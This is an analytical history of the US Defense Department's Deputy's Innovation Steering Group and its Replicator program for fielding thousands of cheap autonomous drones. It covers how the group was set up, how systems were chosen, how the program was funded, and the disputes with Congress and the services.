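# The Deputy's Innovation Steering Group and the Pentagon's Replicator drone initiative

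## How the steering group was set up and what powers it had

The Deputy's Innovation Steering Group (DISG) was a committee of senior US Department of Defense officials that existed from August 2023 to January 2026. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and the department's second-ranking civilian, created the group and co-chaired it with Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its first task was Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. Hicks's successors abolished the group in the Department of War's *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026).

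The DISG was an internal management body set up to get new equipment to troops faster. It did not regulate weapons makers, and it was not an independent check on autonomous weapons, because its members ran the organisations that buy, test and use them.

Most of the detail about how the steering group worked comes from people who took part, above all from *Move Fast and Scale*, a history that Hicks and her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman published in June 2026. The fullest account by anyone else is *Is Replicator Replicable?* (2025), a Harvard student study by Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler based on 29 interviews. It is not entirely an outsider's view, because one of the three had worked at the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys and adapts commercial technology and that coordinated Replicator.

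### The gap between a prototype and mass production

The services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force) buy most American weapons. The combatant commands, which direct US forces in a region or function, use them. Indo-Pacific Command is one example. Before a service buys a new system, it normally needs a requirement, a formally approved statement of a military need. Getting one can take up to two years, according to Haley and colleagues. The service must then fit the system into a budget that it plans about two years ahead. A small company with a working drone but no orders may not survive that long. Pentagon officials call the stage at which such products fail the "valley of death".

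*Defense Innovation Unit* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that DIU made 450 awards for prototypes between fiscal years 2016 and 2023. By DIU's own count, 51 percent of the completed prototypes went on to production, though a production contract can be small. DIU concluded that its work in those years had had limited effect, partly because the department struggled to scale up what DIU had shown to be possible.

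In 2021 Hicks asked Heidi Shyu, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, to map how new technology moved through the department. Hicks and Sherman write that the map showed several valleys of death, where projects stalled. Some stalled between basic research and advanced development, and others between a prototype and a "program of record", a program with an established place in the budget. Even programs of record stalled before they reached production in useful numbers. Hicks told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2023) that the step to large-scale production was one of the "most vexing" valleys. Hicks and Sherman concede that some of this filtering is healthy because the department cannot buy everything, but they complain that good products failed along with bad ones and that established contractors had an unfair advantage.

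The military services ranked cheap drone programs below ships, fighter jets and long-range missiles, and officials who spoke to Haley and colleagues thought of the programs as "orphans". The Pentagon calls these drones "attritable". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) explains that attritable drones cost comparatively little, so the department tolerates a greater risk of losing them. The definition contains no price. Hicks and Sherman recall that one service asked for a clearer definition that would not conflict with its other plans.

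### The first steering group and two earlier efforts

The DISG grew out of a weaker body, the Innovation Steering Group. In a Department of Defense memo of 11 March 2021, *Governance Structure for Deputy Secretary Managed Processes*, Hicks told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to establish and chair the group, which would advise the department's leaders on science, technology and the movement of technology into use. Decisions on budgets and management stayed with the Deputy's Management Action Group (DMAG), which was chaired by Hicks and the Vice Chairman and typically met weekly. Innovation issues would reach the DMAG only "by exception".

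Hicks and Sherman describe the 2021 group as the first department-wide body at four-star level for this work. In the memo, however, Hicks placed it among the three-star bodies that review topics before the DMAG takes them up, although an under secretary chaired it. Hicks said in 2021 that the group would also process requests for experiment money, according to FedScoop's *DOD elevates CTO and launches new innovation steering group*.

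The group's main product was a list of barriers to innovation. Hicks and Sherman say that it identified more than 40, ranked them and made particular Senate-confirmed officials responsible for fixing them. They report progress on three: the rules for approving software to run on Pentagon networks, the backlog of security clearances for industry, and the training of staff who buy weapons. The Department of Defense fact sheet *Structuring Change to Last* (2024) differs slightly, citing "nearly 50" pain points and an Innovation Ecosystem initiative that Hicks launched in November 2022. The two accounts may well describe the same exercise. Neither document includes the list, so outsiders cannot check how many of the barriers were removed.

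Two other efforts from this period shaped the DISG more directly. The first was the Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER), which the department set up in October 2021 to pay for experiments that served several services at once. Projects competed for a place, and the successful ones had a better chance of funding in the next budget than a single service might have given them. Of the first 23 projects RDER field-tested, nine were technically mature enough to move to the services for further development and production. Hicks and Sherman's best example is a Marine Corps targeting system that RDER brought forward by five years. That is a reasonable success rate for experiments, but a project that has moved to a service may still be far from mass production, and RDER's research money could not be used to buy systems in large numbers.

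The Competitive Advantage Pathfinders (CAP), which began in April 2022, worked on existing programs. William LaPlante, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, soon took charge. His teams picked promising programs that were missing their budget or schedule targets and removed whatever internal rule or procedure was holding them up. One team took a system the Navy used to protect ships and fitted it to an Army platform to protect vehicles.

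The department credits the first six pathfinders with an average saving of two to four years, but it gives this average as a range, and the fact sheet omits the original and revised schedules needed to calculate it. The figure also comes from programs that officials had picked because they looked fixable. Still, the DISG's method came from CAP. In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, compared CAP's quick results with the slow work on system-wide barriers. She advised Hicks to have the department's leaders work on one big capability that they could deliver soon, in the hope that wider change would follow.

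### The charter of 28 August 2023

Hicks signed the DISG's charter on the day she announced Replicator. The Pentagon did not publish the five-page memo at the time, but DefenseScoop obtained a copy, and its article *Pentagon’s newly elevated Innovation Steering Group preps for first Replicator event* is the best contemporary account. Hicks moved the group up from the under secretary's level and made it report directly to her. She told it to find and carry out solutions to important operational problems in under 18 months. It would work on joint gaps that, in her words, "the services are not fully resourcing".

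The steering group was to take one gap at a time, in 18-month sprints. Hicks and Sherman reproduce the four conditions for choosing one. The gap had to be a key operational problem that was joint, meaning it concerned more than one service. Work on it had to be falling short of the necessary speed and scale. Forces had to need a solution in less than one full cycle of the department's five-year spending plan, and emerging commercial technology had to offer a way of reaching one sooner. The last two conditions rule out a new submarine or bomber and favour the kind of supplier that DIU already dealt with. The two chairs could choose any gap that met the conditions. At the start of each sprint, they would also list a few systemic barriers they expected to have to remove.

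The DISG did not have to build a long-term program, which is usually the first step. Hicks wrote that its solutions could include new operational concepts as well as equipment, and that they "may or may not become programs of record". That left open who would pay for maintenance and training once a sprint ended.

The Pentagon departed from the charter quite early. The charter allowed 18 months, but Hicks publicly gave Replicator 18 to 24. In September 2024, while that first effort was still running, the Pentagon announced a second, Replicator 2, on defence against small drones. Haley and colleagues found that the two then competed for time in the same meetings, and that the first usually took priority because its deadline was closer.

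The charter did not mention Replicator. Hicks and Sherman explain that Hicks left out both the name and the choice of attritable autonomous systems as the first gap, which kept them out of the wide circulation a charter gets. Some weeks later, a Pentagon spokesperson confirmed to DefenseScoop that the charter and Replicator were connected. Hicks and Sherman argue that, because the services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands had all cleared the charter, their leaders had in effect agreed to the concept behind Replicator. This overstates their agreement, because they had approved only a procedure for Hicks and Grady to pick the subject, and the subject then surprised many of them. Haley and colleagues report confusion across the department after the announcement, and resistance from the services once they learned how much of the cost they would bear.

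### What the chairs could do

Hicks gave the group no budget or purchasing office of its own. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports that in a speech on 6 September 2023 she promised no new bureaucracy and no request for new money in fiscal 2024, and said she would rely on existing funds, programs and legal authorities. The services continued to manage their own purchases.

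This was partly a lesson from Robert Gates, who as Defense Secretary had used a central task force to push surveillance aircraft into Iraq and Afghanistan. Congressional appropriators disliked the arrangement. Hicks and Sherman add that such centralised efforts bring little lasting change to the offices that manage service programs.

The DISG's powers were therefore those its chairs already had. As deputy secretary, Hicks could change internal policy, settle disputes between offices and direct resources within the limits that Congress set. Grady could speed the approval of requirements. Dozens of offices, including the testers, the budget staff and the information officers, can each block a Pentagon program, and almost nobody below the Secretary and the deputy can overrule them all. Hicks told the Defense Writers Group that she and the Vice Chairman could "sit on top of all that" and order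 a barrier removed. ExecutiveGov (2023) quotes her on the need to bring leaders "around that DISG table" so that systems ready to scale did so. This arrangement depended on both chairs continuing to give it their attention.

### Members, meetings and staff

Haley and colleagues list the members as the service secretaries, the combatant commanders, senior leaders from the Joint Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and the heads of several technology offices, including DIU and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. The DISG met quarterly, so Hicks and Grady could have chaired only about six regular meetings before she left office in January 2025.

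The Defense Innovation Working Group (DIWG) handled more of the work. It met roughly once a month under Doug Beck, DIU's director, and included every DISG member except the two chairs. The DIWG gathered proposals from across the department, prepared matters for decision and dealt with obstacles between the DISG's quarterly meetings.

Under the charter, DIU was the main source of staff for the DIWG. According to GAO, it was also a member of the DISG and its executive secretary. Hicks called DIU Replicator's "engine room". Her 2021 memo had given the staff work for other meetings she chaired to an administrative directorate with no technology of its own to promote. DIU knew the companies and contracts far better than such an office could, but it was also helping to set the agenda for decisions in which it had a stake. The charter's other assignment was for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence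 Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's office for data and AI, to supply a data analytics platform "as appropriate". Hicks and Sherman do not describe what CDAO supplied or whether the DISG relied on it.

The group benefited a good deal from its resemblance to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which approves requirements that affect more than one service. The Vice Chairman also chairs the council, and Haley and colleagues found that nearly the same people attended both. They must mean attendees rather than formal members, because the council's members are senior uniformed officers, while the DISG's included civilian service secretaries.

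The overlap mattered because Hicks had launched Replicator without a formal requirement. DIU later asked the Joint Staff to find requirements that the council had already approved and that matched the selected systems. It needed them mainly to secure funding. Officials who had sat through the DISG's discussions were unlikely to refuse. Haley and colleagues say the paperwork for rapid purchases is often done in this order, and they see negligible risk in this for existing commercial products. But a requirement found after the department has chosen what to buy is a weaker test of whether anyone needs the system.

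### Work outside Replicator

The DISG was meant to do more than oversee Replicator. Hicks and Sherman write that Hicks and Grady intended it to reduce barriers across the whole innovation system as well as run the chosen sprint, and Haley and colleagues describe it as overseeing various broader initiatives. There is much less evidence of decisions it made in this wider role. Hicks and Sherman credit three reforms to a steering group, but it was the one Shyu led before the charter. *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative to Accelerate All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2023), by the Defense Innovation Unit, lists three things the DISG and the DIWG had been doing since September 2023, all of which concerned Replicator. The department's August 2024 fact sheet describes its innovation programs at some length but doesn't credit any of them to the DISG.

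The DISG may have settled other matters in private, as Pentagon committees often do, but there appear to be no public minutes or list of decisions. GAO excluded both the DISG and the DIWG from its review of DIU, the one detailed official audit of DIU from the period.

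## How the group chose and pushed Replicator systems

### The choice of cheap autonomous systems

By the summer of 2023 Hicks had accepted Shanaberger's advice to concentrate on one capability, and she thought first of uncrewed systems. Earlier in her career she had seen Gates struggle to get more surveillance drones out of the Air Force. Some years later she watched the Navy scale back its plans for a carrier-based strike drone, which ended up as a refuelling aircraft. Hicks and Sherman concede that the Navy may have been right, but they still treat both episodes as signs of resistance within the services that only pressure from the top could overcome.

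The military argument for Replicator was that China could outbuild the United States in almost everything. Haley and colleagues quote Hicks as saying that China had "More ships, more missiles, more people". On a panel published as Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), General David Berger, a former head of the Marine Corps, recalled concluding by 2019 that American technology would no longer make up for Chinese production, and that autonomous systems could let a smaller force cover a much larger area. Ukraine's use of cheap drones against Russia strengthened the case.

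Drones were a slightly odd way to counter China's numerical advantage, because China makes most small drones. The Chinese company DJI controlled 90 percent of the consumer market, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*. Hicks saw this as another reason to act, because large Pentagon orders might help an American drone industry grow. She did not expect drones to replace ships or long-range missiles.

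Hicks sent Shanaberger to sound out trusted contacts in every service and in the acquisition and research offices, and their response was encouraging. Indo-Pacific Command had recently told Hicks and Grady how such systems could help it, and had put them at the top of its list of things for DIU to speed up. Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin gave his support. Hicks and Grady then settled the goal, the type of system and the timeline at one of their weekly one-on-one meetings.

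Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy official, and his team checked whether the goal was achievable. They looked for suitable programs that were already funded or in the budget request then before Congress, and concluded that there were enough for the first 12 months. This work produced the target of "multiple thousands in multiple domains". Horowitz knew the subject well, but he had been arguing for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons for a decade, so he was not a sceptical examiner.

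### The announcement and the dispute over surprise

Hicks announced Replicator on 28 August 2023 at a National Defense Industrial Association conference. She promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of drones in 18 to 24 months and learn a process it could reuse for other equipment. Haley and colleagues say a third aim was to make American manufacturers work with some urgency in peacetime.

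Hicks had not yet chosen any systems. She and Sherman compare this to the moonshot, where the goal and the date also came first. Her team had begun by drafting a press release and answers to likely questions, a method borrowed from Amazon. They found the drafts useful later, when other officials tried to add their own aims.

Very few people knew about Replicator before Hicks's speech. The Secretary, the Vice Chairman and some White House staff had seen the speech, and Hicks's office sent the final text to the service secretaries' staff the evening before. C4ISRNET's *Replicator* (2023) reports that acquisition officials in the audience huddled in a hallway afterwards to improvise talking points. Several congressional aides had no advance notice either. None of the more than 20 industry executives and investors who spoke to the outlet said they had known.

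The services felt slighted, and they also had a practical complaint. Before troops can use a new drone, their service has to train operators, work out tactics, assign people and arrange storage and repairs. Haley and colleagues found that the lack of consultation delayed this planning, which frustrated the services further. They consider this the biggest bureaucratic obstacle to getting new equipment into use, however quickly the department buys it.

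Hicks replies that wide consultation would have let people dilute or delay the plan, as she had seen happen to other leaders' ideas. Once she had made the promise in public, the department could not quietly drop it. Hicks and Sherman also say that the complaints "only laid bare" the department's business-as-usual culture. That argument is too convenient, because it treats any objection as evidence for their side. Their fear of dilution was reasonable, though. Haley and colleagues accept that surprise made early resistance less likely, though they recommend telling the services sooner in future.

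Some of the confusion also arose because Hicks launched Replicator without a full plan for discussing it publicly and her own staff were not entirely sure how it would work, according to Air Force Times. A senior official had warned her to expect eight or nine months of bad press.

### From nominations to the first tranche

The DISG held its first meeting, which lasted two hours, in late September 2023, a month to the day after the announcement. Some service leaders wanted more market research before anyone picked systems, while others already saw which of their own programs would fit. Several combatant commands brought lists of systems they had tried in pilot projects, and some offered to test equipment. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, told C4ISRNET that it had volunteered as a "sandbox". Hicks, who chaired the meeting, and Sherman remember the group coming together unusually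 fast.

Selection then took three steps, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023). Officials first worked with Indo-Pacific Command to identify the missions that needed cheap autonomous systems. The services then reviewed projects they already had under way and nominated candidates. Finally, DIU and its partners compared the candidates against a set of criteria. C4ISRNET adds that the DIWG checked whether companies could make each system in large numbers and whether it performed as promised, before sending its top choices to the DISG.

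The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2025, quoted by Haley and colleagues, listed the criteria for Replicator systems. A system had to meet a need that combatant commanders had identified, be technically mature or able to mature in time, and be possible to produce at scale. Hicks told reporters that each unit would cost tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and should last three to five years.

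The DISG could rescue a program that a service was neglecting, but because it relied on nominations, most of the initial candidates were projects that someone in a service had already started. DIU planned separate competitions to bring in new products.

Hicks approved the first tranche, or batch of systems, "right before Christmas", Aditi Kumar, a senior DIU official, said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Official Says Replicator Initiative Remains On Track*. Hicks sent some of the other nominations back for further development and analysis, and several of them returned in the second tranche. Hicks and Sherman consistently write that Hicks approved the systems, so it seems that the DISG advised her and she made the decisions, although press accounts describe the group as the place where systems joined Replicator.

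### Doing the steps at the same time

Identifying a need, confirming the requirement and selecting a system usually happen in sequence and can take one or two years. Officials had about three months between the first DISG meeting and the December decision. Hicks later gave an example of how they saved time. Normally, a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military department pass a memo from one office to the next, each confirming that a product meets an approved requirement. For Replicator, officials from all three settled the question together on a secure call, bringing in their superiors if necessary.

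Some staff matched products to needs. Others examined production lines, estimated unit costs, and searched for existing contracts the Pentagon could use to place orders quickly. A separate group calculated the total cost and looked for money to cover shortfalls.

Hicks distinguished this from "concurrency", the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished, which has caused trouble in fighter programs. The distinction holds for products that companies were already selling, but it is weaker for some systems that Replicator came to include, which were still prototypes when Hicks announced them.

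Her example also depends on having an approved requirement to check against, which the Joint Staff had to find after the fact. Haley and colleagues note that broadly written requirements make this easier because they can cover a product that nobody had in mind when they were approved. Officials also drew on needs the Army had already endorsed and on projects from RDER, the earlier program of joint experiments, so they did not always have to start from scratch.

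### DIU and the services between meetings

Kumar joined DIU as its principal deputy director that autumn and helped run Replicator from day to day. On the Brookings panel she said that every organisation did its usual job, only faster. The services led the purchases, sometimes with DIU as a partner. Combatant commanders worked out how to use the systems, and the department's research and engineering office handled the approach to testing. DIU brought them together and passed problems upwards. Its leaders sent Hicks a written update every week, and Shanaberger attended the monthly DIWG meetings and reported back to her.

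Kumar admits that there was tension and that not everything went well, and she thinks it would have been easier in some ways if DIU had tried to do much more of this itself. But she argues that the services would then have had no stake in the result and no reason to change how they bought things.

DIU took a more direct part where it ran competitions for commercial products, using a process called the Commercial Solutions Opening. It publishes a short description of a problem and gives bidders about ten days to submit proposals of up to five pages or fifteen slides. DIU invites the best bidders to pitch, then negotiates with the winners. It signs the contracts under a legal authority called "other transactions", which avoids most standard procurement rules. Haley and colleagues put the usual time for selection and negotiation at two to three months, although the average had risen above six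 months in fiscal 2023 because DIU had more competitions to run.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says* (2024), Hicks reported that the Pentagon had made some competitive Replicator awards three to four months after Congress provided the money, about 66 percent less than the normal contracting time. Counting from that point slightly understates how long the process took, because DIU had opened one competition, for small uncrewed boats, on 30 January 2024, nearly two months before Congress passed the budget.

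The boats are probably the best example of DIU and a service helping each other. More than 100 companies applied to DIU's PRIME competition. T. S. Allen, who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until the summer of 2025, told the Brookings audience that the Navy had already wanted an uncrewed fleet. In his view, Replicator gave the Navy a mandate to change how it bought one, and DIU's competitions let it work with newer companies. He expects the maritime work to be the initiative's most important effect.

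### The systems in the two tranches

The Pentagon announced part of the first tranche on 6 May 2024 in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). It announced the second tranche on 13 November in *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), and DIU named the software suppliers a week later. The loitering munitions in the table are drones that circle until they have a target, then crash into it and explode.

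| Announced | System | Maker | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2024, tranche 1 | Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition |
| 13 November 2024, tranche 2 | Ghost-X | Anduril Industries | Small drone for Army companies, for reconnaissance and finding targets |
| 13 November 2024, tranche 2 | C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Same Army role as Ghost-X |
| 13 November 2024, tranche 2 | Altius-600 | Anduril Industries | Loitering munition for the Marine Corps |
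| 13 November 2024, tranche 2 | Enterprise Test Vehicle | Prototypes from Anduril, Integrated Solutions for Systems, Leidos Dynetics and Zone 5 Technologies | Modular Air Force drone for trying out new components and weapons |
| 20 November 2024, software | Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT) | Anduril, L3Harris Technologies and Swarm Aero | Coordinates large groups of drones |
| 20 November 2024, software | Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology (ORIENT) | Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat | Makes command and control links harder to disrupt |

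The table is incomplete because the Pentagon kept other selections secret. The first tranche also included uncrewed boats and counter-drone systems, and the second included cheap long-range strike weapons and more maritime systems.

Most of the named aircraft were existing products. Switchblade 600 dated from 2020 and was already in use by the Army. Ghost-X and the C-100 were on DIU's list of approved drones before Replicator selected them. This was deliberate, and Kumar gave Switchblade as an example of a product that was ready to scale. She recalled that AeroVironment was still making it in single digits, over a period she did not specify. DIU also made what she called bets on less finished products, knowing that some might not arrive in large numbers within two years. The Enterprise Test Vehicle appears to be one of these, since four companies were still building competing prototypes nine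 months before the deadline.

It is less clear how the named systems addressed the original problem. Analysts and former officials told C4ISRNET in 2023 that small drones would be difficult to use in defence of Taiwan because American forces would first have to carry them hundreds of miles. Yet Air Force Times later reported that the Pentagon planned to deliver 2,500 to 3,000 systems, more than half of them Switchblade 600s. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, suggested putting the drones on ships. The Enterprise Test Vehicle has a much longer range, at least 500 nautical miles in DIU's original specification, and the secret strike weapons may also help. But on the public evidence, the deadline seems to have influenced the choice of aircraft more than the distances in the Pacific did.

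### Who paid for the second tranche

When Hicks approved the second tranche in the summer of 2024, she began requiring anyone who nominated a system to pay for it, except for the coordination software. She wanted the nominators to treat the systems as their own. Hicks and Sherman say that the services and other offices did not seem to mind, and that they proposed and funded long-range strike weapons and small drones for Army companies. DIU helped by paying for nearly all the initial solicitations, on condition that each project had a credible route to large orders.

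The new rule addressed a weakness in the first tranche, when the services resented paying for someone else's idea. A service that has put its own money into a drone is also more likely to budget for spare parts and training. But the rule favours programs that a service already likes, even though Replicator was supposed to help those lacking that support. The Altius-600, for example, went to an existing Marine Corps program, Organic Precision Fires.

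In its November release, the Pentagon also said that across both tranches it had considered more than 500 companies for contracts and major subcontracts, and had awarded contracts to more than 30. Three-quarters of the winners were "non-traditional" defence contractors, and more than 50 other companies had subcontracts. Hicks and Sherman add that many were working with the department for the first time. This is decent evidence that Replicator reached beyond the usual suppliers. The figures count companies, not dollars, so they do not show how much of the money the newcomers received.

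### Software to make the drones work together

Kumar said that delivering thousands of drones would be of little help to a commander who could not direct them all. The second tranche therefore put heavy emphasis on software. ACT is meant to coordinate the drones' actions, and C4ISRNET's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024) describes ORIENT as a sturdier command-and-control backbone. DIU worked on both with Indo-Pacific Command, the services and CDAO, the Pentagon's data and AI office.

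Breaking Defense (2024) reports that 132 companies submitted 165 proposals for ACT, from which DIU chose three suppliers. For ORIENT, 119 companies submitted 130 proposals, and DIU chose four suppliers. The contracts were for prototypes, and DIU awarded them with only nine months of Replicator 1 left.

DIU tried to buy software separately from the aircraft and boats. That allows more developers to compete and lets the military add abilities to a drone by updating it instead of replacing it. But Haley and colleagues point out that if a drone crashes and different companies made its hardware and software, each has a reason to blame the other. Companies that build whole systems told them that one supplier controlling both would be more reliable, which may be true but is also in those companies' interest.

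### The choice of Replicator 2

Hicks and Grady chose the subject of the next effort much more openly. They had the DISG and the DIWG consider several possible problems, with leaders from the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the services taking part. Austin wrote in his memo of 27 September 2024, *Replicator 2 Direction and Execution*, that the Department of Defense had spent several months assessing "validated joint capability gaps". This time, officials started from needs that the department had already approved.

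Hicks took the most promising options to Austin, who picked defence against small drones. Austin had commanded troops in Iraq and later led Central Command, and Hicks and Sherman compare the drone threat to the roadside bombs he had seen kill soldiers in Iraq. More recently, in January 2024, an Iranian-made drone killed three American service members at a base in Jordan. Friedland (2024) reports in *DOD Announces Replicator 2* that a military assessment found the drone had probably gone undetected. Drones had also been flying over bases in the United States.

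Austin told Hicks and Grady to oversee a plan through the DISG and to have it ready for the fiscal 2026 budget request. He chose DIU's director to lead the work in collaboration with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who was already responsible for counter-drone policy. The military departments would again do most of the development, production and fielding. The plan was meant to deliver "meaningfully improved" protection for the most important bases and troop concentrations within 24 months of Congress approving the money.

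Replicator 1's two years had started with a speech, months before the money was in place. Starting Replicator 2's schedule at funding was fairer to the people doing the work, but it put the deadline in autumn 2027 at the earliest. The goal was also much vaguer, because "meaningfully improved" could describe almost any result, whereas anyone with access to the records can count delivered drones. Haley and colleagues expected the work to be harder too, since it involved every combatant command and bases around the world, while Replicator 1 had mainly served Indo-Pacific Command.

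Hicks personally called each service secretary before Austin signed the memo, to avoid more complaints about surprise. She had hoped for an announcement in the summer, so the wider consultation may have delayed it by a few weeks, but it doesn't appear to have weakened the plan. This is some evidence against her 2023 argument for secrecy. However, counter-drone defence was easier to agree on, because several parts of the department were already working on it and the first tranche of Replicator 1 had included some counter-drone systems.

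## Limits on the group: money, Congress and autonomous weapons policy

Hicks and Grady could decide which drones the Pentagon should buy in large numbers, but the DISG had no money to buy them. Hicks told reporters in November 2023 that Replicator was "not a program line" and that "the money is in the programs", meaning drone projects that the services and combatant commands were already running (Department of Defense, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table*). If those projects needed much more money, Congress had to approve it, either in the next budget or by letting the department move funds between accounts.

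### How the Pentagon found the money

Hicks and Sherman write that before the launch, Hicks's team estimated that Replicator would cost about $500 million in its first year and planned to request another $500 million for fiscal 2025. The first year was harder to pay for because the department had sent Congress its fiscal 2024 request before Replicator existed. It would have to use existing budget lines or add to them by reprogramming, or moving money that Congress had approved for another purpose.

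The Pentagon can move small sums without asking Congress. For procurement in fiscal 2024, it needed approval to move more than $15 million or 20 percent of a budget line, whichever was less. If a service had a hypothetical $40 million line for a small drone, officials could add up to $8 million without approval. To reach $300 million this way, they would have had to add the maximum to 38 lines of that size. Reprogramming also had a yearly ceiling, which Hicks recalled as $6 billion.

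The department sent Congress a reprogramming request that included money for Replicator on 31 January 2024. The request was classified, but Stars and Stripes (2024) put Replicator's share at $300 million and reported that all four defence committees had to approve the request. Defense Daily's *Congress Considering DoD Reprogramming to Ramp Up, Accelerate Replicator* reported that, almost four weeks later, the chairman of the House defence appropriations panel was "generally supportive" but still trying to understand what Replicator needed. Hicks and Sherman say the request drew on fiscal 2023 money from less important, underspent accounts and would cover most of the first tranche.

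In March 2024, six months late, Congress passed the fiscal 2024 defence budget, which included "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator. Both Defense News' *Replicator gets 200 million in newly released defense spending bill* (2024) and Inside Defense's *DOD corrects Replicator inaccuracy, providing rare glimpse into budget decision process* treated this money as separate from the $300 million request. The two sums added up to the $500 million that Hicks had said she wanted for the year.

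Hicks and Sherman instead say that the two figures overlap, because Senate appropriators cancelled the money in the accounts that the Pentagon had offered in its request and appropriated it again in the new law. They add that Congress and the Pentagon had agreed to publish only a rough total, lower than the real one, because naming the budget lines would have revealed what kinds of drones the department was buying first.

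The Pentagon's May 2024 announcement of the first tranche supports this account. It put Replicator's fiscal 2024 funding at about $500 million, of which about $300 million came from the appropriations law "supporting the Department's reprogramming request" and the rest came through existing authorities. The $500 million total is therefore correct, but adding the $300 million request to the $200 million in the law gives that figure only by coincidence. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service was still listing the request and the money in the law as separate sums.

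For fiscal 2025 the Pentagon requested the planned $500 million, and MeriTalk reports that Hicks put the two-year total at $1 billion. Congress then passed no regular defence budget for that year, so the department operated under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes each budget line at the previous year's level. Hicks and Sherman say the Pentagon had never before spent a full year under one. In April 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million so far, half the planned total with about four months to go.

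Congress seems to have provided the missing money in the reconciliation law of 4 July 2025, a large tax and spending package outside the regular budget, which included $500 million for "preventing delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities". Hicks and Sherman think this funding made up for the stopgap, and its amount and wording are consistent with that. But it came less than two months before the August 2025 deadline, too late for a manufacturer to order parts and build many more drones.

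Hicks and Sherman estimate that the same law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems that Replicator 1 had bought. This is their own reading of the funding lines, and they don't expect the Pentagon or Congress to confirm it. In April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for DAWG, the group that took over Replicator 1, up from $225.9 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request, which would still need Congress's approval, was more than 50 times what Hicks had planned to spend on Replicator 1 in two years.

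Hicks's best-known figure for Replicator's cost was much too high. Hicks and Sherman quote her as saying that it would take "about 0.5 percent" of the defence budget, but in the department's transcript she says "less than 0.5 percent". The Washington Times (2024) gives the fiscal 2025 defence request as $849.8 billion. Half a percent of that is about $4.2 billion, while Replicator's $500 million is 0.06 percent, so "less than" is true but misleading and "about" is too high by a factor of eight. She may have meant 0.05 percent, which would have been close. When a reporter checked the figure with her, she replied "Less than 5 percent probably in this space in general", apparently referring to autonomous systems as a whole.

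### What the Senate would accept

In July 2023, a month before Hicks announced Replicator, the Senate Appropriations Committee refused to give the Pentagon blanket permission to start programs outside the yearly budget cycle. In a report that Hicks and Sherman quote at length, the committee argued that such permission would "undermine the constitutional authority of the Congress" over spending. But it also noted that Congress usually approved individual requests to start programs mid-year, and it complained that the department had not fully used its power to reprogram funds. The committee preferred the services to run their own purchases.

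Hicks treated this as a set of instructions, which helps explain why she left purchasing with the services and made DIU mainly a coordinator, even though a central office with its own money would probably have been faster.

House appropriators were keener on a central fund and had proposed a $1 billion "hedge portfolio" for DIU to manage. Some service leaders wanted to use it for Replicator. Hicks considered this but avoided endorsing it in public, because the proposal was not in the president's budget and she feared that linking it to Replicator would make Senate appropriators more likely to block it. DIU's accounts eventually received $983 million for fiscal 2024. DIU could choose whether to spend part of this on research, procurement or maintenance, which is unusual for Pentagon money.

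### The House hearing of October 2023

A House Armed Services subcommittee held a public hearing on Replicator on 19 October 2023, with three witnesses from think tanks. According to the transcript, *Can It Work?* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024), the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, wanted the initiative to succeed but doubted that the Pentagon could meet the timeline.

William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute made the most detailed case against the schedule. In his written statement, *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), he estimated how long each normal step took once a technology was mature. Approving a requirement took two to three years, getting the money into a defence budget took another three, and choosing a supplier could take almost two more. Building a production line, which a company would start only after those steps, took a further 18 to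 24 months. The steps total eight and a half to ten years, and the last one alone would use up Replicator's entire schedule.

Greenwalt did not think Replicator was a bad idea, but he argued that it would "undoubtedly fail" unless the Pentagon took it outside the ordinary rules for buying and budgeting. Congress had already created several ways of doing this, including the "other transactions" that DIU used and the "middle tier" of acquisition, which bypasses much of the requirements process. He complained that officials had undermined these shortcuts by bringing back old procedures.

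Hicks's plan avoided many of the steps on Greenwalt's list. She chose projects that already had funding, and some, such as Switchblade 600, were already in production. A month later, she also told reporters that the department could use alternatives to the standard acquisition process, including the middle tier. This approach suited existing products well but was weaker for those that still needed a factory.

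Greenwalt and Hicks disagreed more about the budget. Greenwalt wanted flexible money that the department could commit within the same year, while Hicks had decided to stay within the normal process because the Senate insisted on it. The stopgap budget in 2025 showed the risk of her choice, and Hicks and Sherman concede that their plan "did assume a regular process". But if she had defied the appropriators, she might have got no money at all. The Congressional Research Service notes that money not tied to a single year would give lawmakers less control over defence spending.

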